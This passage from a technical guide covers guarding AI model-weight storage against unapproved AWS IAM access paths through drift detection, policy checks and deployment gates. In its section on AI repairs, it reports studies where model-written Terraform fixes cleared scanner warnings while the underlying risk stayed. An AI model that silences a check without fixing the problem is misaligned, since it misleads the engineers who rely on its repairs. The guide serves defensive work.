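|---|---|---|
| Change 1: ci-deploy can assume backup | No change | No change |
| Change 2: backup can decrypt | Gains backup and ci-deploy | Gains backup's direct access and ci-deploy → backup |
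| ci-deploy can also assume train-job | No change | Gains ci-deploy → train-job |
| backup loses decryption | Loses backup | Loses backup's direct access and ci-deploy → backup |

The third edit doesn't change the list of readers, but it lets ci-deploy keep its access after the fourth. Some new steps only lead in a circle, which causes an unnecessary review but doesn't hide anything.

Lost steps are also worth reporting, because they may mean that a repair worked, that a job is about to fail, or that the reading was incomplete.

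Cartography includes a basic version of this comparison. Its guide *How to use Drift-Detection* describes saving a query's results to a file, then comparing two files to list new and missing rows. A user can compare new results with a fixed baseline file or with the most recent file. Using only the most recent file is risky because an unapproved path appears as new once and then becomes part of the baseline. The team needs to compare the current graph with both the previous graph, to find recent changes, and the approved-path list, to find paths that are still unapproved.

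### The approved-path list

Each entry should give the full path, any conditions on its steps, an owner, a reason, an approver and an expiry date. A security product can enforce part of this. Snyk's *Configure risk acceptance workflow* describes how an administrator can require an approver's name, an approval date and an expiry date, and limit how far ahead the expiry date may be.

The list should record the path because approving only the reader would also approve every route that reader later gains. AWS's *Archive rules* describes a rule that automatically archives any new finding about a chosen principal's access. If the team had such a rule for ci-deploy, it would not be alerted to the new route through train-job. The list should also record any conditions on the path. If the team approved a step only for requests from the company network, removing that restriction should count as a new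 path.

Approving a step in an attack path also approves it for everyone who can already reach that step. A request to let backup decrypt should therefore list both backup and ci-deploy as new readers of the weights. Writing down why each one needs access can expose unnecessary access, since ci-deploy, the build system, needs to start a backup but not to read the weights.

To build the first list, the team can start with an empty one and ask each bucket's owner to claim the paths they need. It can then set a short deadline for unclaimed paths and check access logs to see which ones a running job still uses. The team shouldn't just approve everything in the current graph, because that would include forgotten access like that in the Qubole intrusions.

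With 300 entries and a 90-day expiry limit, the team renews or removes between three and four entries a day, so a longer limit makes sense for stable paths such as train-job's. When an entry expires, its path should show as unapproved again. BloodHound Enterprise similarly still counts accepted findings towards the organisation's measured risk, and SpecterOps' *Risk acceptance* stresses that accepting a finding doesn't fix it.

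The list also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can approve their own access. A simple safeguard is to keep it in a repository where a second person must review every edit.

### Responding to an unapproved path

1. **Confirm the path.** Reread every policy on it, including the limits and conditions. Nobody has to read the weights to do this.
2. **Find the change and its author.** The graph comparison gives the new steps, and the change events show which identity edited the role, key or policy behind each one. If that identity is the deployment tool, the author is whoever wrote the code change. If no event explains the step, AWS may have updated a managed policy or an event may have been lost.
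3. **Decide what to do with the access.** The team can revert the change, adopt it into the code or accept it for a limited time.

If the supposed author doesn't recognise the change, the team should treat it as an intrusion, first closing the path and ending open sessions, then checking the logs for anyone who read the weights while the path was open.

| Decision | When it fits | What the team does after Change 2 |
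|---|---|---|
| Revert | Nobody needs the access | Removes backup's permission to decrypt |
| Adopt | The access is needed permanently | Adds the permission to the code and the path to the approved list |
| Accept for a time | The access is needed until a known date | Records the path with an expiry date |

Sometimes the step to remove is an older one. If backups need decryption, it may be better to adopt Change 2 and revert Change 1, then give the build system a way to request a backup without assuming the role.

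If a team temporarily accepts a permission without adding it to the code, the next Terraform deployment will remove it, perhaps during the repair that needed it. The team can avoid this by adding the permission to the code with an end date. Adopting a resource that was never declared also requires an import, which links the existing resource to its new code.

### Automatic reversal

Only 7% of respondents to Firefly's 2026 survey could fix drift within an hour through automation. Even an hour is too slow against an intruder who needs eight minutes. A program can revert a change in seconds, but that change may be a repair that keeps a service running.

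A drift-aware change set makes every resource in a stack match the template, including those the new template doesn't change. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* recommends previewing the result to check whether it would undo a fix from a recent incident. It also warns that if one stack attaches a policy to a role in another, the change set can treat the attachment as drift and remove it. For example, if one stack declares train-job and another attaches the policy that lets it decrypt, reverting the first stack could remove that policy and stop training.

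Reversing drift can also leave an attack path open. Drift-aware change sets keep tags whose names aren't in the template, so a path opened by adding such a tag stays open. They also ignore the actual state of some resource types, including the records that let outside systems, such as a build service, sign in to AWS. If the deployment fails, CloudFormation restores the resources to their state just before the deployment, including any direct edits.

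Automatic reversal interrupts more work when people make more legitimate changes without recording them. If one in 20 of the example's 10 daily changes opens an unapproved path, and four out of five of those are genuine repairs, automatic reversal would interrupt a repair about every two and a half days. Engineers would soon ask for exemptions, so they need a quick way to register emergency access before they use it.

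A program that removes only the permission that opened the attack path is safer than redeploying a whole stack. It saves the old policy so that the on-call engineer can restore it immediately. It should also stop and alert a person after a few reversals in an hour, since many new paths appearing at once may come from a planned deployment or an error in the graph.

### How well AI repairs drift

Yang and colleagues built NSync, an AI system that updates infrastructure code to match the cloud. It reads the log of API requests, discards changes that someone later undid, and writes the missing code. They tested it on 372 artificial drift cases in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each.

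| | Correct on the first attempt | Correct within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The 80% figure is the safer guide because, with three attempts, a team would need some way to recognise the correct one. A better model wouldn't fix NSync's main limitation, which is that it treats all drift as changes to keep. If an intruder had made Change 2, NSync would write it into the code and the drift tools would then report that everything matched, but the approved-path list would still show the path as unapproved.

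Faulty tools can also mislead AI agents that investigate drift. Abuzakuk and colleagues made a log or metrics tool return empty results, much like a collector that treats a failed read as a clean one. Their system, RIVA, requires two different checks before it reaches a conclusion. With a faulty tool, it completed 50.0% of tasks, compared with 27.3% for a standard agent. With working tools, the figures were 43.8% and 28.0%. RIVA scored higher with a faulty tool than with working ones, which suggests that the results are noisy. The tasks also involved diagnosing faults in a test system, not comparing permissions with code.

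Repairs to the code itself need checking against actual permissions. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models on fixing security warnings in Terraform code, and evaluated 96 repairs from each. Between 83% and 90% of the repairs removed the warning. For each model, reviewers then examined 14 repairs to real projects and judged that 8 to 10 of them left the original risk in place. The model analysed most closely had ten such repairs, nine of which involved the same warning about overly broad permissions.

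Those rates probably don't apply to repairs in general. Only 14 of the 68 real projects could produce plans to compare without extra set-up. When Alsaid and colleagues added the set-up and reviewed 31 cases, they found no repairs of this kind. Even so, a team should check that a repair removes the path from the recomputed graph, because a scanner's warning can disappear while the permission remains.

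## Checking single policies before deployment

Drift detection finds a new path only after it has opened. If a change is made through infrastructure code, the team can check it before deployment and block it if necessary. The simplest checks examine one policy at a time. Some match patterns in the configuration files, while others use logic to analyze every request a policy could allow. Both run quickly, but neither can show that Changes 1 and 2 together let ci-deploy read the weights.

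### Pattern rules

Policy as code means writing security rules as programs that test a configuration automatically. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a common free tool that uses rules written in the Rego language. HashiCorp's Sentinel does a similar job within the company's Terraform products. Checkov, a free scanner, comes with ready-made rules.

The Rego rule below reads a Terraform plan and rejects any role policy that allows reading files in weights-prod, unless the role is on a named list.

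```
approved := {"train-job", "backup"}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_iam_role_policy"
    role := rc.change.after.role
    not role in approved
    doc := json.unmarshal(rc.change.after.policy)
    some st in doc.Statement
    st.Effect == "Allow"
    st.Action == "s3:GetObject"
    startswith(st.Resource, "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod/")
    msg := sprintf("%s may not read weights-prod", [role])
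}
```

If a statement in the plan satisfies every line of the rule, the rule adds a message to `deny` and the pipeline stops the deployment. The table shows three common ways an engineer could write the action when giving ci-deploy permission to read the bucket.

| Action in the policy | Why an engineer might write it this way | Can ci-deploy read the files? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "s3:GetObject" | It is the only action needed | Yes | Rejected |
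| ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectTagging"] | The job also reads the files' tags | Yes | Accepted |
| "s3:Get*" | It replaces a long list of read actions | Yes | Accepted |

The rule misses the second version because a list isn't equal to a single piece of text, and the third because it treats the wildcard as literal text. To fix both, the team can turn single values into lists and test whether each pattern matches s3:GetObject. Bucket names need the same changes. The rule also covers only policies written directly into a role, so bucket policies and policies shared between roles need separate rules.

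A plan can also lack values that become available only when Terraform applies it, such as the identifier of a key that hasn't been created yet. If a policy's text depends on one of these values, the plan may not contain the text, so the rule can't evaluate it and `deny` stays empty. A second rule should send any policy with missing text to a reviewer.

Rules can have bugs. *RegoMender* (2026) collected real fixes from 2,847 GitHub repositories that maintain Rego policies to build test cases for automatic repair. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a sensible routine for new rules: compile them, run a style checker and write unit tests. The three versions in the table would make good tests, along with a policy for train-job that the rule should accept.

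Checkov comes with numbered checks that pass or fail each resource in a Terraform plan (*Does Fixing Break Security?*, 2026). For example, CKV_AWS_145 tests a bucket's encryption. These checks cover general good practice, so they don't test which buckets hold weights or who should read them. Some are unhelpful here. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), one of the most common failures, with 534 findings, was a bucket with no copy in another Region. Copying weights-prod would create a second set of weights to protect, so the team should turn this check off for weight buckets unless it needs the copy.

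### How accurate scanners are

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often scanners catch a policy that grants access to particular data. The closest results are for other kinds of configuration.

Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, ran ten scanners on files that each contained one deliberate flaw, covering 79 recommendations. Mei and Fu (2026), in *IntelliSA*, tested a rule-based scanner on 80 files for Puppet, a tool that configures machines. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) covers files that control automated builds, the kind of work ci-deploy does.

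| Files scanned | Scanner | Problems found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes test files | KICS | 54% | about 100% |
| Kubernetes test files | Kubescape | 43% | about 55% |
| Kubernetes test files | Checkov | 38% | about 100% |
| Puppet files | GLITCH | 94% | 42% |
| GitHub Actions workflows | zizmor | 59% | 23% |
| GitHub Actions workflows | poutine | 11% | 57% |

The last column for Kubernetes is calculated from the scanners' coverage and combined accuracy scores. The figures are probably near-perfect partly because the test files were secure apart from the planted flaw. Real files contain many more things that look wrong but aren't. In one of Mei and Fu's examples, GLITCH reported a default database username as a secret because the variable's name contained "user".

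The Kubernetes scanners were weak on access control. The best, KICS, found 12 of 26 problems with roles and service accounts, and Checkov found five. Scanners with more rules didn't always find more problems. Kubescape had 262 rules but found fewer problems than Polaris, which had 44.

A rule's accuracy also depends on what it has to establish. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) tested a scanner on programs that connect AI models to outside tools. When the scanner could identify a problem from a narrow pattern in the text, 79% to 93% of its alerts were correct. When it had to determine how the program later used a value, only 17% to 24% were correct. Permissions are a different subject, but checking them is likely to involve the same difficulty. A scanner can easily find a policy that names weights-prod, but whether a new permission leads to the weights also depends on other policies.

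Severity ratings are a poor basis for blocking deployments. Krieger and colleagues found that scanners rated the same missing setting anywhere from 0.1 to 9.5 out of 10. In Shaw's *Compared to What?* (2026), none of the 14,017 Checkov findings had a severity rating, because Checkov provides ratings only with a commercial subscription. The team should instead choose a short list of rules that block a deployment and let the rest produce comments.

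Small changes need checking too, especially when AI writes them. Shaw compared 1,196 AI-generated files with 634 written by people, and the AI-generated files had about 3.5 times as many findings per resource. The ratio rose to 4.9 in files with a single resource, which reviewers are most likely to approve without a close look. Half of the tasks asked for an insecure setting, but every model still did worse than the human baseline when Shaw excluded those tasks.

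One small model in Shaw's study had almost no findings because it produced almost no parseable infrastructure code. A deployment gate therefore needs to count the resources it examines, as a drift check does.

### Comparing the old policy with the new one

AWS's custom policy checks, introduced in 2023, avoid the problem of alternative spellings by using Zelkova, AWS's solver-based tool. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* takes an old and a new version of a policy and returns PASS or FAIL. Let *Old*(*r*) be true if the old version allows request *r*, and *New*(*r*) if the new version does. The check tests whether any request satisfies

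*New*(*r*) ∧ ¬*Old*(*r*)

A new version of a policy passes if it allows no request that the old version denied. Rewriting "s3:GetObject" as a one-item list therefore passes, while changing it to "s3:Get*" fails because the wildcard also allows other actions.

The check also detects when a new policy drops a condition. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets users start and stop only machines tagged with their own name. The new policy lists the same two actions without that condition, so it fails the check, even though a search for new actions alone would find none.

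*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula but measures how much two policies differ by counting the requests that satisfy it in each direction. For weights, the count matters less than which requests are new, because one extra way to decrypt may do more harm than a million extra ways to read a public website.

AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* takes one policy and a list of actions, resources or both. If the list includes both, the policy fails when it allows at least one of the actions on at least one of the resources. A team therefore can't use a single check to test whether a policy allows both reading the bucket and decrypting with the key. The team has to run the check once for each permission and combine the results, which is difficult when the two permissions are in different policies.

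A third check tests whether a resource's policy allows public access. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update* lists buckets, keys and role trust policies among the types the check covers.

### What the checks find in Changes 1 and 2

Change 1 adds ci-deploy to backup's trust policy. A policy fails CheckNoNewAccess if the solver finds even one request that the new version allows and the old one didn't. This one fails because it newly allows ci-deploy to assume backup. It passes a CheckAccessNotGranted test for reading weights-prod because the bucket doesn't appear in the trust policy. The table also includes Change 2, assuming the engineer makes it in a separate new policy for backup that grants only the right to decrypt.

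| Check | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New access compared with the old version | Fails | Fails |
| Access to read weights-prod | Passes | Passes |
| Access to decrypt with weights-key | Passes | Fails |
| Public access | Passes | Doesn't apply to a role's own policy |

For Change 2, the old version is an empty policy or one that grants nothing relevant. The decryption test correctly fails, but ci-deploy does not appear in the result.

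The new-access check catches both changes only because it fails every policy that grants anything more than before. If half of the organisation's 2,000 daily permission changes widened a policy, the check would fail 1,000 times a day, and at most 10 of those failures would involve changes that affect the weights. Reviewers would soon start approving the failed changes without reading them.

The team can narrow the scope by requiring a review only when the policy belongs to a weight bucket, its key, or a role that has at least one of the two permissions needed to read the weights. Roles with only one permission must be included because backup can't yet decrypt when ci-deploy gains the right to assume it, so the check would otherwise skip Change 1. The scope should also include roles that can assume any of these roles.

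Another way to reduce false alarms is to compare the new version with a fixed reference policy that sets an upper limit on permissions. AWS suggests writing one that allows actions broadly and then denies the dangerous ones. A reference for ordinary roles could allow everything except reading weight buckets and using their keys, so a new policy would fail only if it granted one of those permissions. For backup's trust policy, the reference could list the approved callers, so adding any of them would pass and adding ci-deploy would fail.

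### Running the checks in a deployment pipeline

In AWS's sample pipeline, each proposed edit to the main code branch triggers two checks, one against a reference policy and one against a list of sensitive actions. The pipeline posts any failure as a comment on the edit, where the engineer and reviewer can see it before merging. Engineers can also run the checks on their own computers.

AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that a policy fails if the solver can't reach a definite answer. That is the right default for weights, although someone then has to read the policy. Each failed check identifies only one statement, so an engineer may have to fix and resubmit a long policy several times. The service can also return an error, for instance when the pipeline sends too many requests, and the gate should treat that as a failure too.

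The checks use only the text of the policies they receive. They can't look up which accounts belong to the organisation, so AWS warns that they can't compare access that depends on conditions about the caller's account or organisation. If an engineer replaces a list of the company's 200 accounts with a condition that admits the whole organisation, a person should review the change. The checks also don't cover key grants, which aren't policies, so a plan that creates one needs a pattern rule.

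### Access previews and other clouds

AWS's access previews account for some of the context around a policy. The team submits a proposed configuration for a bucket, key or role, and AWS returns the findings that would appear after deployment, marked as new, changed or unchanged. According to AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs*, a proposal for a key can include the key's policy and up to 100 grants.

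Previews cover only public access and access from other accounts. AWS's *CreateAccessPreview* requires an analyzer that treats a single account as its boundary. Change 1 should therefore produce no finding if ci-deploy and backup are in the same account. If ci-deploy were in one of the other 199 accounts, the preview should report new access. The team needs an active analyzer in each account and Region where it wants previews.

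This is still an improvement on 2019, when Access Analyzer was new and examined only existing resources. Pulumi's *Running AWS IAM Access Analyzer at Deployment Time* describes a rule that had to create a bucket first, then wait up to 30 seconds for the analysis, by which time the bucket could already be public.

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator instead replays recent access requests under the proposed policy and reports those whose result would change. This helps find jobs that would lose access. However, the simulator could miss new access to the weights, which matters most here, because a principal that has never tried to read them leaves no request to replay.

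On Azure, Azure Policy can reject role assignments that match a pattern, such as a powerful role on a storage account. This is closer to the Rego rule than to a logical comparison. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that little research has focused specifically on Azure permissions. One option is QUACKY, an open-source research tool that analyses both AWS and Azure policies, according to *CloudSec* (2023). Huawei Cloud's *Checking Whether a Policy Has New Access* documents a new-access check with the same name as AWS's.

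### Denying access across the organisation

All these checks try to predict what a change will allow. A deny policy needs no prediction because the provider applies it to every request, and it also works against direct edits.

In AWS, the best fit is a resource control policy. This statement, attached to the account that holds the weights, denies decryption with weights-key to every role except train-job:

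```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "<identifier of weights-key>",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "<identifier of train-job>"
    }
  }
}
```

With this policy in place, Change 2 has no effect. Backup can't decrypt even if its own policy, the key's policy or a grant allows it, so ci-deploy gains nothing by assuming the role. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* confirms that such a policy also applies to principals from outside the organisation, which a service control policy wouldn't.

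Resource control policies don't protect resources in the organisation's management account, so the team shouldn't store weights there. They also don't cover keys that AWS manages for the customer, so the team should encrypt the weights with a key it controls. Nor do they restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf.

A mistake in a deny policy can stop training for everyone. AWS recommends trying the policy on individual test accounts before applying it more widely, and searching the request log for refused requests. The team also has to update the policy whenever it approves a new reader. Generating the policy's exceptions from the approved-path list would keep the policy and the list consistent.

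The statement above limits which role can decrypt the weights but not who can assume that role. If an engineer lets ci-deploy assume train-job, ci-deploy can read the weights as train-job despite the denial. A second statement can limit which roles may assume train-job, but the team must then limit who can assume those roles, and so on back along the chain. The denial also covers only the named key, so it doesn't protect copies of the weights encrypted with another key.

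## Checking a proposed change for new paths to weight storage

To catch Changes 1 and 2, a deployment gate has to test the plan against the graph instead of testing each policy separately. It applies the planned changes to a copy of the current graph and searches for unapproved paths to the weights. The search takes seconds. It is harder to handle plans with missing values, overlapping deployments, and cases where the gate can't reach an answer.

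### From a plan to an answer

The gate works through five steps:

1. Export the plan. Terraform can save a plan and convert it to JSON, a format that programs can read. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that the JSON gives each resource's planned action and its values before and after.
2. Copy the policies and settings behind the graph, and replace the ones that the plan changes. A plan contains policies, not edges, so the gate can't simply add edges from it.
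3. Re-evaluate the affected edges and find the live steps, meaning those that lead to the weights.
4. Discard steps that were already live and steps that belong to an approved path.
5. Return pass, fail or undetermined, with the offending path.

If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are a bucket's live steps before and after the plan, and *P* is the set of steps on its approved paths, step 4 leaves

(*L*₂ \ *L*₁) \ *P*

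The gate calculates this twice, first with only definite edges and then with conditional and undetermined edges included. If the first calculation leaves any steps, the plan fails. If only the second does, the result is undetermined. Otherwise the plan passes. An unapproved path that already existed doesn't block the plan, because the engineer who wrote the plan may have nothing to do with it.

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, can call an outside program at fixed points in a deployment. According to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*, it can send the plan's JSON to the program after planning and wait up to 10 minutes for a result. This also works for plans that nobody intends to apply, so an engineer can see the gate's result while a colleague is still reviewing the edit. Ten minutes is enough for the example organisation, where even a change to an organisation-wide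 policy takes about a minute and a half to evaluate.

A deployment also passes through intermediate states. Suppose ci-deploy can already assume backup, and a plan removes that permission and lets backup decrypt the weights. The final state is safe, but if Terraform adds the decryption permission first, ci-deploy can read the weights until the removal takes effect. If the removal fails, the path stays open. The gate can detect this by running a second test that includes everything the plan adds and nothing it removes. If only that test fails, the engineer should split the plan and deploy the removal first.

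### Values that don't exist yet

Suppose a plan creates a new key and a policy that lets backup decrypt with it. The policy is a single piece of text that includes the key's identifier, so all of it stays unknown until AWS creates the key and assigns that identifier.

The JSON marks such values in a separate field, `after_unknown`. HashiCorp warns that the plan's summary of final values omits them, so an unknown value looks the same as one that was never set. A gate that read only the summary would miss backup's new policy. Sometimes a whole block is missing. *JSON plan output data missing?*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, describes a disk with nine unknown settings, including its encryption key and source snapshot. The JSON replaced all nine with the single word "true".

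A policy's text can also be unknown during planning when no identifier is missing. Many teams have Terraform assemble a policy from data that it looks up during planning. If that data depends on a resource with a pending change, Terraform postpones the lookup until it applies the plan. A small edit to that resource can therefore leave the policy's text out of the plan, even if nobody meant to change the policy.

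The gate can respond in three ways.

| Response | What happens to the example plan | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The engineer creates the key first, then plans the policy separately | Many harmless plans need two deployments |
| Assume the worst | The gate treats backup as if its new policy allowed everything | Most such plans fail in accounts that hold weights |
| Recheck just before applying | The policy is still unknown | Helps only if the key already exists |

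The gate can assume the worst about an unknown policy and still pass some changes. A role that can do anything in its own account still can't read a bucket in another account unless a policy there grants it access. If an account has no weight storage, and no policy elsewhere grants access to any of its principals, the gate can pass an unknown role policy there. Most of the example's 200 accounts probably meet both conditions. An unknown trust policy is also harmless if its role has no path to the weights.

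A recheck just before deployment can catch changes made since the plan, but it can't resolve unknown values, which appear only while Terraform is applying the plan. The team has to split the work so that the first deployment creates the key without granting access to it. The next plan then contains the policy's full text. The JSON also has a `complete` field, which is false when another round of planning is expected. The gate should check each round as a new plan.

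A sensible first step is to assume the worst about any unknown policy and pass the plan if it still opens no path to weight storage. Otherwise, the gate returns "undetermined" with a request that the engineer split the plan. The JSON lists the resources that an unknown policy refers to, which helps a reviewer guess the policy's purpose. But it omits the text around those references, so the gate shouldn't pass a plan based on that list.

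### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Suppose backups need to decrypt the weights, so the team has approved backup's direct access in advance. One engineer proposes Change 1, which lets ci-deploy assume backup. Another proposes Change 2, which lets backup decrypt the weights. The gate's result depends on which graph it starts from.

| Change tested | Starting graph | New unapproved step | Result |
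|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | Neither change | None | Pass |
| Change 2 | Neither change | None, since backup is approved | Pass |
| Change 2 | Change 1 included | ci-deploy → backup | Fail |
| Change 1 | Change 2 included | ci-deploy → backup | Fail |

If the gate checks both plans against the original graph, both pass, and once they are deployed ci-deploy can read the weights.

Database designers call this problem write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates it with a hospital that must always have a doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call, and both ask to be taken off. Each request runs as a transaction that reads the same copy of the data, counts two doctors on call, and removes one, which leaves nobody on call. Locking only the records each transaction changes doesn't help, because one changes Alice's record and the other changes Bob's. Locking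 every record each transaction reads would prevent the error. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* gives a similar example with two bank accounts whose combined balance must not go below zero.

Terraform's own protection against stale plans has the same gap. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform stores a serial number with each saved plan and rejects the plan if the number in the state file has changed. The number covers only one state file. If one team manages backup's trust policy and another manages its permissions, in separate state files, Terraform will apply both plans without an error.

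The risk grows with the time between the check and the deployment. If the example's 10 relevant changes a day happen at random:

| Gap between check and deployment | Chance of another relevant change |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7% |
| 5 minutes | 3% |
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 8 hours | 96% |

Most of those changes won't combine into a path, but if a plan passes the check in the morning and waits all day for approval, reviewers can't rely on that result.

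#### One deployment at a time

The simplest solution is to finish each deployment before checking the next. HCP Terraform already does this within a workspace, which is a set of resources with its own state, but two workspaces can deploy at the same time. A single queue for the whole organisation would be too slow, because 2,000 permission changes a day would take 100 hours at three minutes per deployment.

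Even a strict queue can fail if the graph lags. Suppose Change 1 finishes at 10:00 but the graph doesn't show it until 10:03. If the gate checks Change 2 at 10:01, it uses a graph without Change 1 and passes Change 2. The gate therefore has to keep a record of each plan it has passed until the graph includes the result.

#### A merge queue

A merge queue tests proposed code changes in combination. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, GitHub creates a temporary branch for each change, containing that change and all those ahead of it. If Change 1 is first in the queue, the branch for Change 2 contains both. The gate fails that branch, and GitHub removes Change 2 from the queue. If Change 1 drops out instead, GitHub rebuilds the branch without it, and Change 2 can pass.

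GitHub also lets administrators accept a group of edits when only the last one passes, on the grounds that the combination works. They should turn this off for edits that affect access to weights. If one edit opens a path and the next closes it, the combination will pass, but the path will be open between the two deployments.

Uber built a more elaborate queue, SubmitQueue, for software used by more than 4,000 engineers. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that SubmitQueue can test a later change both with and without an earlier one. If the two results match, the later change doesn't have to wait. Change 2 passes alone but fails after Change 1, so it would have to wait. Choosing more carefully which combinations to test cut Uber's use of testing resources by about 53% and its 95th-percentile waiting time by 37%. Those figures are for building and testing software, which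 takes far longer than searching a graph.

The number of combinations doubles with each pending change, but adding a permission never closes a path, so the gate can start with one search of a graph that includes everything the pending plans would add and keeps everything they would remove. Loosening a limit or deleting a denial counts as an addition. If the search finds no unapproved path, no selection of those plans can open one in any order. For 10 pending plans, this one search replaces 1,023. The gate needs to test smaller combinations only if the search finds an unapproved path.

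A merge queue still covers only one branch of one repository, and merging an edit isn't the same as deploying it. The team therefore also needs a check at deployment.

#### A recheck with a short lock

Rechecking each plan just before deployment narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since two deployments could recheck in the same second and both pass. To prevent this, the gate can take a lock for the few seconds that the check lasts:

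1. Take the lock and load the latest graph.
2. Add the permissions from every plan that has passed but doesn't appear in the graph yet.
3. Test the new plan against the result.
4. If it passes, add it to the list of passed plans.
5. Release the lock and start the deployment.

If Changes 1 and 2 arrive together, one gets the lock first and passes. The gate then tests the other with that change included, and fails it. At three seconds per check, 2,000 changes a day across all 200 accounts would occupy the lock for 100 minutes. A plan leaves the list when the graph has reread every policy the plan changed, or when somebody cancels the deployment before it starts.

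A database can provide the same protection without the gate holding a lock. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an AWS database that cancels a transaction only if another has written to the same records. To avoid write skew, its designers help customers arrange their data so that conflicting transactions have to write to a shared record. For the gate, that record could be a version number for all weight storage. Each relevant deployment would increase the number before it starts, and a plan checked under an older number would have to be checked again.

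| Method | Catches overlapping changes in one repository | Catches them across repositories | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment at a time | Yes | Yes, with one queue for everything | Long waits |
| Merge queue | Yes | No | Extra plans and tests |
| Recheck with a short lock | Yes | Yes | A list of passed plans to maintain |

The team in the example should use the recheck for every deployment, and a merge queue if it already has one. Engineers learn about a conflict earlier with the queue, when it is easier to fix.

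### How old a graph the gate should accept

A stale graph can make the gate wrongly pass or wrongly fail a change. If someone made Change 1 by direct edit three minutes ago and the graph doesn't show it yet, Change 2 passes when it should fail. Change 2 can also fail wrongly, because someone has just reversed Change 1 and the graph still has the old edge. Wrong passes are worse, but wrong failures also do harm because engineers learn to ask for exceptions.

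A failure after a recent removal may be correct, though. If ci-deploy started a session as backup before losing the right to assume that role, the session would gain the ability to decrypt as soon as Change 2 took effect. The gate's message should include the old edge's expiry time so the engineer knows when to try again.

The table of gaps also applies to the graph's age. With a graph up to five minutes old, the chance of missing a relevant change is at most about 3%, while with a graph rebuilt nightly, a miss is almost certain by evening. Five minutes is a reasonable limit for the example because the rest of the pipeline already has the same target. The gate should measure age from the last test change that came through, since an event stream with no recent events might be broken.

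If the graph is older than that, the gate can start a short scan of the roles, the 40 weight buckets and their keys. The scan takes just under six minutes, within HCP Terraform's 10-minute limit. If it fails, the result is undetermined.

The plan can also show where the graph is out of date. Terraform normally rereads the resources it manages before planning, so the "before" values in the plan's JSON are usually fresher than a nightly scan. If backup's old trust policy in the plan differs from the graph's copy, the gate should reread the role before deciding. The gate should make this comparison using the JSON, because Terraform's printed summary can leave out changes made outside Terraform. According to IBM, which owns HashiCorp, newer versions print a note about those changes only when they relate to something the plan will modify.

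### Changes that don't go through the gate

The gate checks only the plans it receives. Direct edits, other deployment tools and AWS's updates to its own managed policies can all change access without a plan. To reduce such changes, the team can block everyone except the deployment role from editing the weight buckets' policies, their keys, and the roles that lead to them. Because the deployment role can give itself access to the weights by rewriting a key's policy, it needs its own entry on the approved-path list and should be separate from ci-deploy, which runs ordinary builds.

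To find the remaining changes, the team can try to match each change event with a plan that passed the gate. An event without a match records a change that the gate never tested, and the event pipeline should check that change's effect within minutes. The team can also count unmatched events each month to measure how much the gate covers. If the count is high, making the gate more accurate will achieve little.

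### Emergency exceptions

During an outage, an engineer may need a change that the gate would block. The team should have a quick, recorded way to allow it, since otherwise people will make the change directly.

HashiCorp's service shows one way to divide the responsibility. When a policy written in its Sentinel language fails at the "soft-mandatory" level, the deployment pauses until someone with a permission separate from the one needed to deploy overrides the failure, as HashiCorp's *Manage and view runs* describes. A failed "hard-mandatory" policy ends the deployment. An override applies to one deployment, but the access it allows can last indefinitely, so the gate has to keep its own record of when each exception ends.

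Suppose backup needs to decrypt the weights for a two-hour repair, and the team hasn't approved this access. A security engineer on call approves an exception that names every path it would open, the reason and the end time. The engineer making the repair then writes the end time into backup's policy as a condition, so AWS stops honouring the permission after two hours even if nobody removes it. The gate should refuse an exception without such a condition. While the exception lasts, the gate treats the permission as present when it tests other plans, so a proposal for Change 1 would fail.

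### Who may change the gate

Anyone who can edit the approved-path list, the gate's rules or its settings can let a path through. If these files are in the same repository as the infrastructure code, a single change could both open a path and approve it. The gate should therefore read these files from the last approved version, never from the change it is testing. A change to the list then needs a separate review by the bucket's owner and someone from the security team before any plan can rely on it.

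The setting that makes the gate mandatory needs the same protection. In HCP Terraform, a check can be mandatory or advisory, and HashiCorp's *Run tasks* explains that a failed advisory check produces only a warning. An administrator could switch the gate to advisory during an incident and forget to switch it back. A separate program should read the setting in every workspace daily and raise an alert if it has changed.

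### When the gate fails

If the gate crashes or can't reach the graph, the deployment system must either block the change or allow it unchecked. HCP Terraform treats a timeout or an unexpected error as a failure, and blocks the change if the check is mandatory.

Suppose the gate is unavailable 1% of the time. At 10 relevant changes a day, about 36 a year would arrive during a failure. If the gate blocks them, those deployments are delayed. If it allows them and one in 20 opens an unapproved path to the weights, about two such paths open each year. Avoiding those two paths is worth a few dozen delays, particularly if most failures last minutes.

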